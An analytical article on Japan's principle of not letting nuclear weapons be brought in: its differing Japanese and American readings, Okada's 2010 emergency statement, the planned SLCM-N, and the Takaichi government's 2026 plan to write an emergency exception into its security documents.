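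Japan counts a nuclear weapon as introduced even if it never leaves the ship carrying it. While the Diet was debating the treaty, the defence minister, Munenori Akagi, said that the United States would have to consult Japan before a nuclear-armed ship of its Seventh Fleet entered Yokosuka. Japanese governments have kept to that position ever since, and later extended it to ships passing through territorial waters. In May 1960 a Foreign Ministry official told the Diet that a nuclear-armed ship merely passing through would not require consultation, but in April 1968 Foreign Minister Takeo Miki said that it would.

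The United States interprets "introducing" more narrowly. In April 1963 Ambassador Edwin Reischauer told Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira that a ship that docks and leaves with nuclear weapons aboard does not introduce them, because nobody has placed or installed them on Japanese soil. Reischauer also relied on a paragraph of the Record of Discussion that left "present procedures" for the entry of American ships and aircraft unchanged. Under those procedures, the United States gave notice of a ship's visit without disclosing what it carried.

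Japanese officials were not persuaded. A Foreign Ministry memo of 13 April 1963 noted that there was no separate agreement on what "introduction" meant. According to a memo quoted in Takashi Shinobu's study of the consultation talks, American negotiators had thought it obvious to the Japanese that "present procedures" covered temporary visits, but the Japanese side had no record or memory of discussing them. The panel doubted that the paragraph could mean what Reischauer said it meant. If it exempted every entry, a nuclear-armed ship could arrive without consultation and stay for years.

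The two readings give different answers for some kinds of visit and the same answer for others:

| What happens | Is it an introduction on the Japanese reading? | Is it one on the American reading? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear-armed ship passes through territorial waters | Yes, since 1968 | No |
| A nuclear-armed ship calls at a port | Yes | No |
| A nuclear-armed aircraft flies over | Yes | No |
| A nuclear-armed ship makes a Japanese port its home | Yes | Unclear |
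| American forces store nuclear weapons at a base | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese aircraft prepare to deliver American bombs stored in Japan | Yes | Yes |

Home-porting is hard to classify under the American reading because the weapons stay on board but the ship keeps returning. Kuramitsu treats the home-porting of a nuclear-armed submarine as a visible form of introduction. The Japanese government has preferred not to discuss it in those terms. American aircraft carriers could carry nuclear weapons in 1972, when the United States wanted to base the Midway at Yokosuka. The Foreign Ministry wrote to the city's mayor about an American plan for crews' families to live overseas, according to a summary published by Kanagawa Prefecture.

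Even for storage on land, the Record of Discussion exempted short-range missiles without their nuclear components. The panel mentions reports that the United States kept weapons in that condition on the Japanese mainland for about ten years from the mid-1950s. It kept the complete weapons on American-run Okinawa, where there were about 1,300 in 1967.

Japan has also limited where its rule applies. In five straits and channels, including the Tsugaru Strait between Honshu and Hokkaido, it claims 3 nautical miles of territorial sea instead of 12, which leaves a lane in the middle outside Japanese territory. Junichi Fukuda writes that the reported reason was to let foreign nuclear-armed ships through without breaching the principles. In the rest of its territorial sea, the government says it would in principle refuse passage to any foreign ship that permanently carries nuclear weapons. In his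 2022 briefing paper, former foreign minister Katsuya Okada asks whether Japan could enforce this and whether international law would allow it.

### Why nobody could settle the question

Since January 1958 the United States has had a policy of neither confirming nor denying the presence of its nuclear weapons in other countries. The policy also covers individual ships and aircraft. The Navy argued that the location of a nuclear weapon was restricted information under American atomic energy law. Secrecy also makes an enemy treat every ship that could carry nuclear weapons as if it did.

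Consultation over port calls would defeat this policy. If the United States asked permission for a submarine to dock, it would reveal that the submarine carried nuclear weapons, and if it didn't ask, it would suggest that the submarine carried none. The panel's official summary concludes that if port calls had required consultation, the Seventh Fleet could not have used Japanese ports and the alliance could not have worked. But no Japanese government could tell voters that it had given up its right to be consulted. The two governments chose not to press each other, which is how the secret understandings on port calls came about.

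Japanese ministers then used the American silence as evidence, telling the Diet that Japan would refuse any request to bring in nuclear weapons and that, since the United States had never made one, no weapons had entered. Okada points out another weakness in this position: a consultation isn't really a consultation if Japan has already decided to say no.

President George H. W. Bush made the question much less pressing on 27 September 1991, when he announced that the United States would remove its tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. The surface ships and attack submarines were the vessels that regularly visited Japan. Ballistic missile submarines kept their nuclear missiles but had little reason to call at foreign ports. After 1992 ordinary port calls no longer involved nuclear weapons, so the two governments could keep their different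 readings of "introducing" and the United States could keep its secrecy.

The withdrawal applied only in normal circumstances, however, and the United States reserved the right to put the weapons back in a crisis. Until 2013 it kept a nuclear version of the Tomahawk cruise missile in storage for attack submarines. Akira Kasai, a Communist member of the Diet, pressed Okada on this in 2010. The lower house Foreign Affairs Committee's minutes, *174-衆-外務委員会-5号* (2010), record that American attack submarines made 500 port calls in Japan between 2000 and 2009, 481 of them by the Los Angeles class, which Kasai identified as the type that could carry the nuclear Tomahawk.

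Okada agreed that the United States had kept the option for emergencies but said it had not used it. When Kasai asked how he knew, Okada replied that he was not aware of any change in the 1991 policy. This was a reasonable inference from what the United States had announced, but Okada had no way of knowing what was on board any particular submarine.

### What SLCM-N would change

The SLCM-N, a planned submarine-launched nuclear cruise missile, would remove the basis for Okada's answer. The first Trump administration proposed it and the Biden administration cancelled it, but Congress kept funding it and required the Pentagon to plan its development. The United States now intends to put it on Virginia-class attack submarines by around 2034. Kuramitsu expects these submarines to carry it through Japanese waters and into Japanese ports.

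American attack submarines visited Japan about once a week in the 2000s. If visits continue at a similar rate, a Japanese government could regularly face a submarine that might be carrying nuclear missiles. It could ask, but the United States would refuse to say. It could assume there were no nuclear missiles aboard, but it would no longer have an American announcement to justify the assumption. Or it could turn away every submarine of the class, including those with only conventional weapons, which would seriously damage the alliance. Okada warned in a 2022 paper that the disagreement could become more serious than before if more ships carried missiles with either kind of warhead.

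If the navy keeps the missile's warheads ashore until a crisis, as it did with the nuclear Tomahawk after 1992, peacetime visits would raise no new problem, but they would if submarines carry the warheads on routine patrols. Kuramitsu adds that governments would find it harder to keep quiet about such visits than they did in the Cold War, because private investigators now have good satellite images and other public data.

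### What Okada said in March 2010

Okada made his statement on 17 March 2010 in the lower house's Foreign Affairs Committee, eight days after the panel published its findings. He belonged to the Democratic Party of Japan, which had taken power from the LDP the year before and ordered the investigation. *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (Tanaka, 2010) reports that when the findings came out, he had said that the United States might have violated the principles in the past but that this was no longer possible.

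In committee he said, in Kuramitsu's translation, that if Japan's security could not be guaranteed "without permitting a temporary nuclear port call", the cabinet in office "would have to stake its very survival on making that decision" and then account for it to voters. He told Kasai that a future government would have to judge whether to keep to the principle to the end or make an exception, and that nobody could bind it in advance. He also said more than once that his own government, under Prime Minister Yukio Hatoyama, would uphold all three principles.

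Okada's statement is narrower than many who cite it suggest. It concerns a temporary port call, in an emergency, by a ship carrying nuclear weapons. Albessard limits it to ballistic missile submarines, but the minutes do not. Newtalk's *日本考慮增加緊急例外條款* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of a report in the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun, describes the exception now under discussion as one for nuclear-powered ships, but nuclear-powered ships already visit Japan regularly. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation group, which wants to loosen the principle, treats the statement as a general power to make exceptions, which goes well beyond a port call. Okada said nothing about storing weapons on land.

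He also left a good deal open:

- He did not say what would count as an emergency, or whether it could begin before anyone had attacked Japan.
- He did not say whether the Diet would have a vote, or whether the public would get its explanation before the ship arrived or afterwards.
- He did not say how Japan would know that it had a decision to make if the United States still refused to reveal what the ship was carrying.
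- He did not mention aircraft. A Diet member had asked him six days earlier about a nuclear-armed plane that had to land in Japan. The ministry's record of that meeting has him answering that Hatoyama would uphold the principles and that the two governments read them differently.

Okada admitted that a future cabinet might break the rule and said that it would have to answer to the voters if it did, but he did not authorise an exception. Later governments adopted his statement as their own position. Fumio Kishida, then foreign minister, told the Diet in February 2014 that Abe's cabinet had inherited it, according to *Foreign Minister hints at breach of Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2014), an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Akahata that condemned him for it. Takaichi's ministers repeated the statement in November 2025.

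### Takaichi's argument

Takaichi argued against the principle in a 2024 book on national power, before she became prime minister. Kuramitsu quotes her as writing that Japan might continue not to possess or produce nuclear weapons, but that not permitting their introduction is "not realistic if we expect the United States to provide extended deterrence". In 2022, she had similarly complained that some people thought the principle even barred ships from passing through Japanese waters and aircraft from flying overhead. She considered this the same as saying that nuclear deterrence did not work at all.

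Her argument assumes that Japan relies on American nuclear weapons, which accurately describes Japanese policy. Sato said so in 1968, the 2022 strategy repeats it, and Okada told Kasai that it was "reality". Opponents of nuclear weapons think Japan should stop relying on them, but that is a separate question from whether it relies on them now.

She also has to show that the weapons must be able to enter Japan, and the case for that is much weaker. A submarine with the SLCM-N could stay in the open sea for long periods and fire from there. Junichi Fukuda, who is sympathetic to stronger nuclear cooperation, thinks that port calls might add even less military value for these submarines than landing rights would for bombers. Port calls would mostly help with supplies and rest for the crew. Successive Japanese governments have also described American protection as reliable since 1992, when ordinary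 port calls stopped involving nuclear weapons.

A defender of Takaichi could say that this record proves little. American ships probably did bring nuclear weapons into Japanese ports during the Cold War, when the Soviet threat was greatest, so Japan had not yet relied on deterrence while the principle was followed in practice. China's arsenal was also far smaller in the 1990s than it is now. Port calls can also serve as a signal, and Albessard reports that some Japanese legislators see an American ballistic missile submarine's visit to South Korea in 2023 as a model.

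Her best argument is probably about the submarines rather than the missiles. If any Virginia-class boat might be nuclear-armed, a strict reading of the principle could keep the whole class out of Japanese ports. Japan can do without visits by nuclear weapons, but it would find it much harder to do without these American attack submarines, which would also hunt Chinese submarines and fire conventional missiles in a war over Taiwan.

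Finally, the argument holds only if the principle would keep the weapons out. Okada's statement leaves that decision to the cabinet in an emergency, and a participant in the Sasakawa group's own workshop remarked that the statement already made port calls with the SLCM-N possible. Albessard concludes that Japan doesn't strictly need to revise the principle. A senior Defence Ministry official quoted by Newtalk sees no need for a review as long as the United States neither confirms nor denies what its ships carry. That may be right in practice, but the government would be back to saying that no weapons had entered because nobody had told it about any, and the panel called the earlier version of that claim dishonest.

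Takaichi replies that a prime minister should not have to improvise. She wrote that the promise to "adhere" to the principles could become an obstacle in an ultimate crisis, and according to Newtalk she tried to have the word removed from the security strategy when she was a minister. After decades of promises never to admit nuclear weapons, a cabinet might hesitate for hours or days when it had little time. The Sasakawa group adds that Japan can't expect much say in American plans for tactical nuclear weapons if it refuses in advance to let them in. These are sensible reasons to plan ahead, because the government has never explained how the principle would apply in a crisis. But they don't show that the principle is unrealistic.

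So the argument supports clearer rules for passage and port calls, especially once the SLCM-N is in service. It hardly supports storing nuclear weapons on land, where they would be easier to destroy and where the two governments already agree on what the principle forbids.

Japan could also improve deterrence without changing the principle, as Atsuko Higashino, a professor at the University of Tsukuba, argues in The Japan Times' *Deterrence can be enhanced without nonnuclear rule change, professor says* (2026). She wants the issue kept out of the new security documents. Her view carries some weight because she sits on the government's expert panel on security, as the minutes of its June 2026 meeting show. The Sasakawa group's list gives her some support, since most of its fifteen recommendations would leave the principle unchanged. These include a secure line between the prime minister and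 the American president and yearly crisis exercises for ministers.

### Five options

Kuramitsu sets out several ways for Japan to deal with the SLCM-N. An older LDP proposal brings the number of options to five. They differ mainly in which visits they would allow.

| Option | Routine port calls | Emergency port calls | Storage on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the principle and Okada's statement | No | The cabinet decides | No |
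| Adopt the American reading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopt "2.5 principles" | Yes, for submarines | Yes, for submarines | No |
| Replace the principle with a "non-strike" aim | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Make the principle law | No | No, unless the law allows exceptions | No |

Keeping the principle together with Okada's statement would be the easiest option politically, and it could work if the United States keeps the new warheads ashore in peacetime. It would not cover routine visits by nuclear-armed submarines, because those aren't emergencies. The government's 2026 plan for a written exception is a version of this option and has the same limit.

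If Japan adopted the American reading, it would no longer need to know what a visiting submarine carried, because weapons that stayed on board would not count as introduced. But the government would have to tell the public that "introduction", which it had explained one way since 1960, now meant something else. After the secret agreements, many people would take this as an admission that the principle had never meant much.

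Adopting the "2.5 principles" would have nearly the same result. Albessard traces the phrase to an internal LDP report of 2011, which proposed refusing nuclear weapons on Japanese soil while accepting port calls by nuclear-armed American submarines. The government would openly give up half of a principle instead of claiming that the principle had always allowed such visits. If the United States does send the SLCM-N on routine patrols, this seems the better approach.

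The Sasakawa group's "non-strike" aim replaces *mochikomasezu*, not letting nuclear weapons be brought in, with *uchikomasezu*, not letting them be fired in. Japan can decide whether to admit an American submarine but not whether China launches a missile, so the new wording would express a hope about other countries' behaviour rather than limit what a Japanese government could do. The group wants the change to open the way to storing nuclear weapons in Japan and possibly to nuclear sharing, which would effectively end the non-introduction principle.

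Writing the principle into law would go furthest in the other direction. Nihon Hidankyo, the main organisation of atomic bomb survivors, has long called for this. New Zealand passed such a law in June 1987, and in a 1988 lecture Kenji Urata contrasted it with Japan, which had a similar policy but no legislation. A Japanese law could take away the discretion that Okada left to future cabinets. It would also expose the conflict with American secrecy, because somebody would have to decide whether each visiting submarine complied. The United States suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand in 1986 because New Zealand refused to admit ships that might be nuclear-armed. Japan would be taking a much larger risk, because it has three nuclear-armed neighbours.

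## The Takaichi government's plan for a written emergency exception

The Takaichi government has moved towards the first of these five options, which keeps the non-introduction principle and leaves emergencies to the cabinet, but it would put the exception in writing. Japanese media reported in November 2026 that the government planned to keep the three non-nuclear principles in its new security documents and add that nuclear weapons may enter Japan in an emergency. The cabinet was aiming to approve the documents on 18 December but had not settled the question by 6 December.

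### How the government's wording shifted

Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. The next month, opposition lawmakers asked her in the Diet whether the revised documents would keep the wording of the principles. The Japan Times reported her answer that "it is not yet at the stage" where she could "definitively state" this. The cabinet had promised in the 2022 strategy that the policy of observing the principles would not change, so she was declining to repeat a promise still in force. Her answer didn't prove that she meant to break it, since a government that has barely begun a review may not want to commit to any wording in advance.

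The two governing parties submitted their proposals for the revision in June 2026. The LDP asked the government neither to keep the principles nor to review them, according to disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki's *「非核三原則見直し」の何が問題なのか* ("What is wrong with 'reviewing the three non-nuclear principles'", 2026). Ishin wanted a "realistic review" of the non-introduction principle, as Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) translates it. The Japanese phrase, *genjitsuteki kento*, is milder and could also mean "realistic consideration", but Kawasaki takes it as effectively a call to revise the principle.

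On 17 July Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi appeared on the online programme of Yoshiko Sakurai, the commentator who had complained about the LDP's one-sided hearing in 2022. Akahata reported that, when asked about the LDP's silence, he said Japan had to change a situation in which people could not even discuss the matter. He continued to call for a debate "without taboo", much as Abe had done.

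In August Takaichi spoke at the ceremonies for the victims of the atomic bombs. At a press conference in Hiroshima on 6 August, she said her administration "firmly maintains as a policy direction" the three principles, but she would not comment on a possible review, according to Jiji Press' *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles*. Three days later in Nagasaki, a reporter asked whether the government was still firmly committed to them. She replied that the government "continues to uphold the Three Non-Nuclear Principles as a fundamental policy" and that she could not speculate on the wording of the documents, according to the official transcript, *Prime Minister Takaichi Spoke to the Press*, from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan.

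Kawasaki noticed that Takaichi's speeches at the two ceremonies used *kenji shite ori*, meaning that Japan upholds the principles, and avoided *kenji shite iku*, meaning that it will go on upholding them. The verb ending alone would be weak evidence, but she had also declined to promise anything about the future in November and at both press conferences, so the choice was probably deliberate. Her wording described the policy at the time, and a later exception would not make it false.

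On 14 October Shinichi Isa of Komeito, the LDP's former coalition partner, argued in the lower house's Budget Committee that neither a prime minister's judgement nor a cabinet decision could overturn the principles, according to the party's account in the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *公明・伊佐氏、非核三原則「持ち込ませず」の見直し論ただす* (2026). Takaichi replied that the government continued to uphold them but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording. According to Xinhua, the newspaper Nikkei concluded that she might leave the principles unchanged but revise what the documents said about them.

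She again ruled out nuclear sharing in that answer. Kawasaki pointed out that, since she rejected both a Japanese bomb and sharing, the remaining dispute was whether Japan would let American ships enter its ports with nuclear weapons aboard.

Kyodo reported the plan for an exception on 5 November. Jiji Press confirmed it on 10 November, adding that the government was leaning towards including the substance of Okada's 2010 statement "in some form" and would decide after hearing from the governing parties and its expert panel. The same day, a senior official told reporters that the government needed to state the exception explicitly, according to a Kyodo story in Xinhua's *Senior Japanese official calls for allowing nuclear weapons into Japan in emergencies* (2026). The official left the exact wording to the LDP and Ishin, which began working-level talks that day.

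A senior official, perhaps the same one, questioned how long the government should go on citing "Okada's answer" and wanted the Takaichi government to use its own words, according to the Nagasaki broadcaster NCC's report *核「持ち込ませず」に例外明記案* (2026). The complaint is understandable, because the LDP has for years based its nuclear policy on an answer that a minister from a rival party gave to a committee. But a government that writes its own version can also leave out Okada's conditions, and the exception as Kyodo and Jiji first described it omitted most of them.

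| | Okada's answer, March 2010 | The exception as first reported, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | In an emergency, if Japan cannot otherwise stay safe | In an emergency |
| What may enter | An American ship carrying nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons |
| For how long | A temporary port call | Unspecified |
| Who decides | The cabinet in office, at the risk of its survival | Unspecified |
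| What the public hears | The cabinet explains its decision | Unspecified |

The final text may restore some of these conditions, since Jiji's sources spoke of keeping the substance of what Okada said. Akahata reported that in committee on 19 November Taku Yamazoe, a Communist member of the upper house, accused the government of *tsumamigui*, or picking out the parts of Okada's answer that suited it. Okada had also said that his own government would uphold all three principles.

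### The preamble to the arms-export rules

In November the government was also considering a change to the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology, Japan's rules for exporting arms. Their only connection to the three non-nuclear principles is a sentence in the preamble, which states that Japan has followed a basic policy of not becoming a military power that threatens others and of "observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles".

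The Asahi Shimbun reported on 24 November that the government might delete this language, according to Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026). The cabinet had already loosened the export rules in April by allowing the sale of lethal weapons in principle. A government source told the Asahi that the preamble dated from the LDP's coalition with Komeito, which was cautious about arms exports, and "no longer aligns" with the current push to expand them.

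A week earlier, officials had given Kyodo a different reason, that the sentence has no direct connection with exports. Newtalk relayed that report but mistakenly placed the sentence in the three security documents. The reason given to Kyodo is easier to accept. Japan's refusal to have nuclear weapons doesn't stop it from selling frigates, so it's hard to see how the reference could hinder a larger arms trade.

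Deleting the sentence would remove a public reminder of the principles in the same month that the cabinet might add an exception. Some people in the governing party had doubts about the deletion for that reason, and sources told the Asahi that it could make the government seem to take the principles lightly. The deletion would not itself allow nuclear weapons into Japan, and the principles would remain in the National Security Strategy.

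### December: the panel, the LDP and the opposition

Some in the LDP were also cautious about an exception, according to TV Asahi. Several people expressed caution on 1 December, when the party's Security Research Commission, which had turned down nuclear sharing in 2022, discussed the revision. China News Service relayed the TV Asahi report in *日本推动修订“安保三文件”引批评* (2026). The report doesn't give their reasons.

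The expert panel was due to submit its report in the week of 7 December. According to Japanese reports carried by China's state broadcaster CCTV in *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026), a draft called the principles an important basic idea that Japan's defence-only policy needed to keep, and noted that some members wanted to discuss the non-introduction principle. The government also says it will keep the principles, so it could accept the panel's advice in full and still add an exception.

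The panel was also considering nuclear-powered submarines (*Japan Panel to Seek Comprehensive Decision on Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, 2026). This is a separate question, because such submarines use a reactor for propulsion and need not carry nuclear weapons.

On 6 December the LDP's policy chief, Takayuki Kobayashi, said on a television programme that the party had not ruled out writing an exception into the principles. Yamazoe, who is also the Communists' policy chief, called the idea absolutely unacceptable. Makoto Hamaguchi, policy chief of the Democratic Party for the People, said Japan should keep the principles, although in 2022 his party's leader had asked for a thorough discussion of them. CCTV reported the exchange and a rise in petitions from local assemblies.

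Kobayashi's remark is much weaker than the senior official's insistence in November that the exception had to be explicit. Resistance in the party may have made the leadership less certain, or Kobayashi may have avoided announcing a decision the cabinet had not yet made.

### What writing it down would change

A written exception would give the cabinet no new legal power, because no law backs the non-introduction principle and Takaichi has said repeatedly that she accepts Okada's statement. Its practical effects would depend on its wording.

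At present, a cabinet that admitted a nuclear-armed ship would be departing from its declared policy. It would have to persuade the country afterwards that it had no choice, and might fall if it failed. A written exception would bring the same decision within declared policy. The National Security Strategy could also name the person or body that decides. If it required a decision by the full cabinet and a prompt report to the Diet, it would be stricter than Okada's answer, which did not mention the Diet. If it named nobody, a prime minister and a few advisers might decide alone.

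A written exception would probably affect planning with the United States most. Japanese and American officials already discuss nuclear deterrence, but under the current rules a civil servant who drafts a procedure for admitting nuclear weapons is preparing to break national policy. With an exception, the two governments could agree in peacetime on how an American request would reach the prime minister, which officials would have clearance to see it, and which ports could take the ship. They could also rehearse the procedure. The United States could still refuse to reveal what a submarine carried, because revising Japan's strategy wouldn't change American policy.

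Chinese military planners would learn little from the exception about where American nuclear weapons might be. Okada's statement has been public for sixteen years, and careful planners already have to assume that Japan might admit ships carrying nuclear weapons during a war. The political message would be clearer, because Beijing would see that a Japanese government had accepted criticism at home to work more closely with American nuclear forces. That might make American protection look slightly more credible, or it might convince China that Japan was gradually giving up its restraint.

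Chinese officials had taken the second view before anyone reported the November plan. According to Xing and Sun (2026), in *警惕！高市放风谋求核突破*, a report for the state-run Global Times, defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi accused Japan of using threats in its neighbourhood as an excuse to rearm and of trying to loosen its nuclear limits gradually. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun invoked Japan's status as a non-nuclear member of the NPT.

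In the same report, Lü Chao, an academic at Liaoning University, argues in more detail that American weapons in Japan would need maintenance and then locally made parts, until a Japanese bomb seemed a natural next step. This might be somewhat plausible if the United States stored weapons in Japan for years. The argument is very weak for a submarine that stays a few days, because American sailors would keep custody of the missiles and Japan would not maintain them. The Atomic Energy Basic Act and the NPT would also still prohibit Japan from building its own bomb.

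South Korea would find it awkward to object to port calls, because it received an American ballistic missile submarine at Busan in 2023. Its government might reasonably worry more about what came after the exception, particularly if senior Japanese politicians were also discussing whether Japan should have a nuclear arsenal of its own.

Exceptions also tend to grow. Yamakawa, a 90-year-old survivor from Nagasaki, told NCC that once you make an exception, it starts to gain strength. Here, a later cabinet could revise the text without a vote, just as this one is doing. After one uneventful port call, the next would seem less exceptional. A long confrontation over Taiwan might also count as an "emergency" for months, turning temporary visits into regular ones.

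Yet unwritten discretion has also grown, through the secret understandings of the Cold War and the Sasakawa group's broad reading of Okada's statement. A narrow written rule might therefore limit exceptions more effectively than a spoken answer open to broad interpretation. It would have to keep the words "temporary" and "port call", and the condition that Japan had no other way to stay safe.

### A submarine asks to enter Yokosuka

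Suppose it is 2036 and China is blockading Taiwan but has not attacked Japan. The United States notifies Japan that it wants to dock a Virginia-class submarine at Yokosuka in two days for food and repairs, after two months at sea. Virginia-class submarines are due to carry the SLCM-N. Japanese officials suspect that the United States has sent some of these missiles to sea because of the crisis, but they don't know whether this submarine has any.

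Under present policy, the government might try to avoid deciding. If no request for consultation comes, officials can treat the visit as routine and tell the Diet they have received none, as ministers did during the Cold War.

The prime minister could instead ask the president in private. If the president confirmed that the submarine was armed, the cabinet would have to apply Okada's test and decide whether Japan could stay safe without the visit. It probably could, because the submarine might resupply at Guam and can fire its missiles from the open sea. The cabinet would then have to either turn the submarine away and lose its help for some days, or let it in and stretch the meaning of the test. It would be making this decision for the first time, in two days, with no agreed procedure.

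A written exception would help with the procedure. If the two governments had used the previous ten years to set up a confidential channel, the American request might reach the right people within hours, along with prepared advice. The United States would still have to choose to tell the cabinet that the submarine was armed. The outcome would then depend on the exception's wording. If it kept Okada's test, the cabinet would face the same difficulty as before, but if it required only an emergency, a blockade of Taiwan would very likely qualify and the submarine could dock.

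The government would then have to decide what to tell the public, and when. Okada promised an explanation but didn't say when it would come. If the government announced the visit beforehand or while it was under way, China would learn that a nuclear-armed submarine was docked at a known pier within range of its missiles. If the government waited until the submarine had left, Yokosuka residents would learn about the risk only after they had been exposed to it. Drafters could require the government to brief party leaders confidentially at once and inform the public within a fixed time, which seems a tolerable compromise.

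If Japan had adopted the American reading, it would have no nuclear decision to make. Missiles that stayed on board would not count as introduced, so the submarine could dock on ordinary notice without anyone revealing what it carried. This is the quickest option and best protects American secrecy, but Japan would have given up its claim to be consulted. A prime minister who feared that the visit would provoke an attack could only ask the United States, as a favour, to send the submarine elsewhere.

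Under a legal ban without exceptions, the government would have to refuse a submarine that it knew was carrying nuclear weapons. The decision would be harder if it didn't know. If the law required an assurance that no nuclear weapons were aboard, the United States would decline to give one, and Japan would close Yokosuka to all submarines of that class in the middle of the crisis. If the law let the prime minister presume that American ships complied, the submarine could dock, but the ban would rest on the same convenient assumption as the present policy. The Diet could amend the law, but it would be very unlikely to manage it in two days and could not do it in secret.

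If China had already fired missiles at bases in Japan, few people would dispute that the emergency was real, and a cabinet might well admit the submarine under Okada's statement alone. The written exception would save time but would probably not change the decision. It matters most before an attack on Japan, when the danger is harder to judge and a port call might do more to provoke one.

The United States could remove much of the problem by promising to keep submarines carrying the SLCM-N out of Japanese ports. It would lose some secrecy, because China would know that no submarine in Yokosuka was nuclear-armed. That loss might matter little for a missile designed to be fired from the open sea, and Japan could ask about such a promise before rewriting its own policy.

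### Whether Japan should write it down

One argument for the exception concerns honesty rather than military strength. Successive governments have told the public that they uphold the principles, but have told Diet committees, which relatively few voters follow, that they might not do so in an emergency. If the government intends to keep this discretion, stating it in the main policy document is more honest, because people can read it there and vote accordingly. The secret agreements give this argument some weight.

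The other main argument is Takaichi's own, that a prime minister should not have to improvise. Crisis exercises would also be more useful if ministers knew beforehand what they were allowed to decide. Advocates can add that China might take American protection of Japan more seriously if it saw Japan prepare for the difficult parts of that protection.

Opponents can agree that Japan should prepare but still ask why it needs a public exception to do so. Officials could draft procedures under Okada's statement, which the government already treats as its position, and avoid the political damage of a public change.

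A written exception would also make it harder for Japan to refuse an American president's request to bring in nuclear weapons. Today, agreeing would mean departing from a policy more than half a century old, and both sides would understand a refusal. Once Japan had announced that it might agree in an emergency, refusing during one could look like a loss of nerve or a disagreement within the alliance. A prime minister who shared Kishi's worry about getting caught up in American nuclear strategy might prefer to keep the principle as a reason to decline.

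Kawasaki calls the exception a loophole and wants Japan to join the treaty banning nuclear weapons instead. An Akahata editorial goes further and calls the review a reckless act that would bring a danger of nuclear war. The danger is real if nuclear-armed ships attract an attack on Japanese ports. But the loophole already exists, and the cabinet is deciding whether to make it official. Doing so could limit the loophole or make it easier to use, and a text as short as the one Kyodo and Jiji first described would mostly make it easier to use.

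The objection about procedure is harder to answer. Kawasaki argues that the cabinet should decide only after the expert panel has reported and the Diet has properly debated its advice. He points out that the Diet has repeatedly affirmed the principles by unanimous resolution, and objects to a single administration changing them without a resolution or even a debate. Isa put a similar argument to Takaichi in October.

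The government can reply that it is keeping the principles and only writing down a position its predecessors held for sixteen years, so it needs no vote now, just as none was needed in 2010. This argument holds only if the exception adds nothing to Okada's answer. If it drops his conditions, or covers aircraft and storage on land as well as port calls, the policy has changed and the cabinet is revising something the Diet declared to be the will of the nation. Even an exception that matched Okada's answer would be hard to reconcile with the strict wording of the 1976 committee resolution.

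A government confident that the exception fits the principles could ask the Diet to pass a resolution endorsing it, with limits on its use, but the timetable leaves almost no time for that. The panel was due to report in the week of 7 December and the Diet's session was due to end on the 12th, so members would have a few days at most to discuss the advice. Unless the Diet extended its session, the cabinet would approve the documents six days after the session ended.

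## Calls for Japan to have its own nuclear weapons

The exception that Japanese media described in November 2026 concerns only the third non-nuclear principle. If Japan abandoned the first two, which bar it from possessing and producing nuclear weapons, it would own its weapons and decide alone whether to use them. Port calls and nuclear sharing would not give Japan that control.

People often do not distinguish calls for a Japanese bomb from calls to allow American nuclear weapons into Japan. Ryall (2025), in *Japan debates nuclear policy amid China, N. Korea threats*, wrote that the LDP would discuss whether to scrap all three principles, although the party was mostly arguing about the third, which bars nuclear weapons from being brought into Japan. According to MP-IDSA's *Japan’s ‘Nuclear Taboo’ 80 Years after Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, a 2025 poll of 125 newly elected Diet members counted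 both a return of nuclear-armed American forces and a Japanese bomb as a "nuclear deterrent". Even under that broad definition, only eight members wanted a nuclear deterrent, six of them from the far-right party Sanseito.

People who want a Japanese bomb usually doubt that the United States would come to Japan's aid, whereas Takaichi objected to the non-introduction principle because she wanted American deterrence to work. Albessard sees the recent debates mainly as an effort to strengthen the alliance, and finds little sign of a temptation to build a bomb.

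South Korea's experience partly supports this reading. In 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol mused that his country could rapidly develop nuclear weapons. That April he and President Joe Biden issued a declaration. South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and the United States promised closer consultation and the submarine visit to Busan, which took place in July. But these reassurances did not end the discussion. In February 2025 South Korea's foreign minister said that nuclear armament was "not off the table", as Victor Cha and Kristi Govella recount in *Why Japan and South Korea Won’t Go Nuclear* (2026).

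Pressure on the third principle could still spread to the others. China's and North Korea's arsenals motivate proposals both to admit American nuclear weapons and to build Japanese ones, and voters who have seen one principle loosened may be less shocked by a proposal to loosen another. A government might also admit American weapons but still not trust the president to use them in Japan's defense. It would then need to make a separate case for a Japanese bomb, and would face obstacles that don't apply to a port call by a nuclear-armed American ship.

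### The remarks of December 2025

On 18 December 2025 a senior official who advised Takaichi on security told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The conversation was off the record, according to Japan Press Weekly (2025), but several news organisations published the remark without naming the official. Azhari (2025) reported that the official cited China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's programme, questioned whether Japan could trust American protection, and concluded that "we can only rely on ourselves".

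The official presented this as a personal opinion and did not expect the government to act on it. Jiji Press' *Senior Japan Official Backs Possession of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) quotes the official as saying that a review of nuclear policy would be difficult under Takaichi because of the political risks and the lack of a national debate. The official also thought that Takaichi did not intend to review any of the three principles, but eleven months later her government was preparing an exception to one of them.

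Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said the next day that the government was "firmly maintaining" the principles "as a policy". He also ruled out nuclear sharing, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025). But he would not comment on the remark or say whether the official would stay, and The Washington Times (2025) noted that nobody denied the reports. When asked whether the remark might damage trust in Japan's work for disarmament, Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi replied that Japan had earned "unwavering trust" in that role, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Press Conference by Foreign Minister MOTEGI Toshimitsu* (2025).

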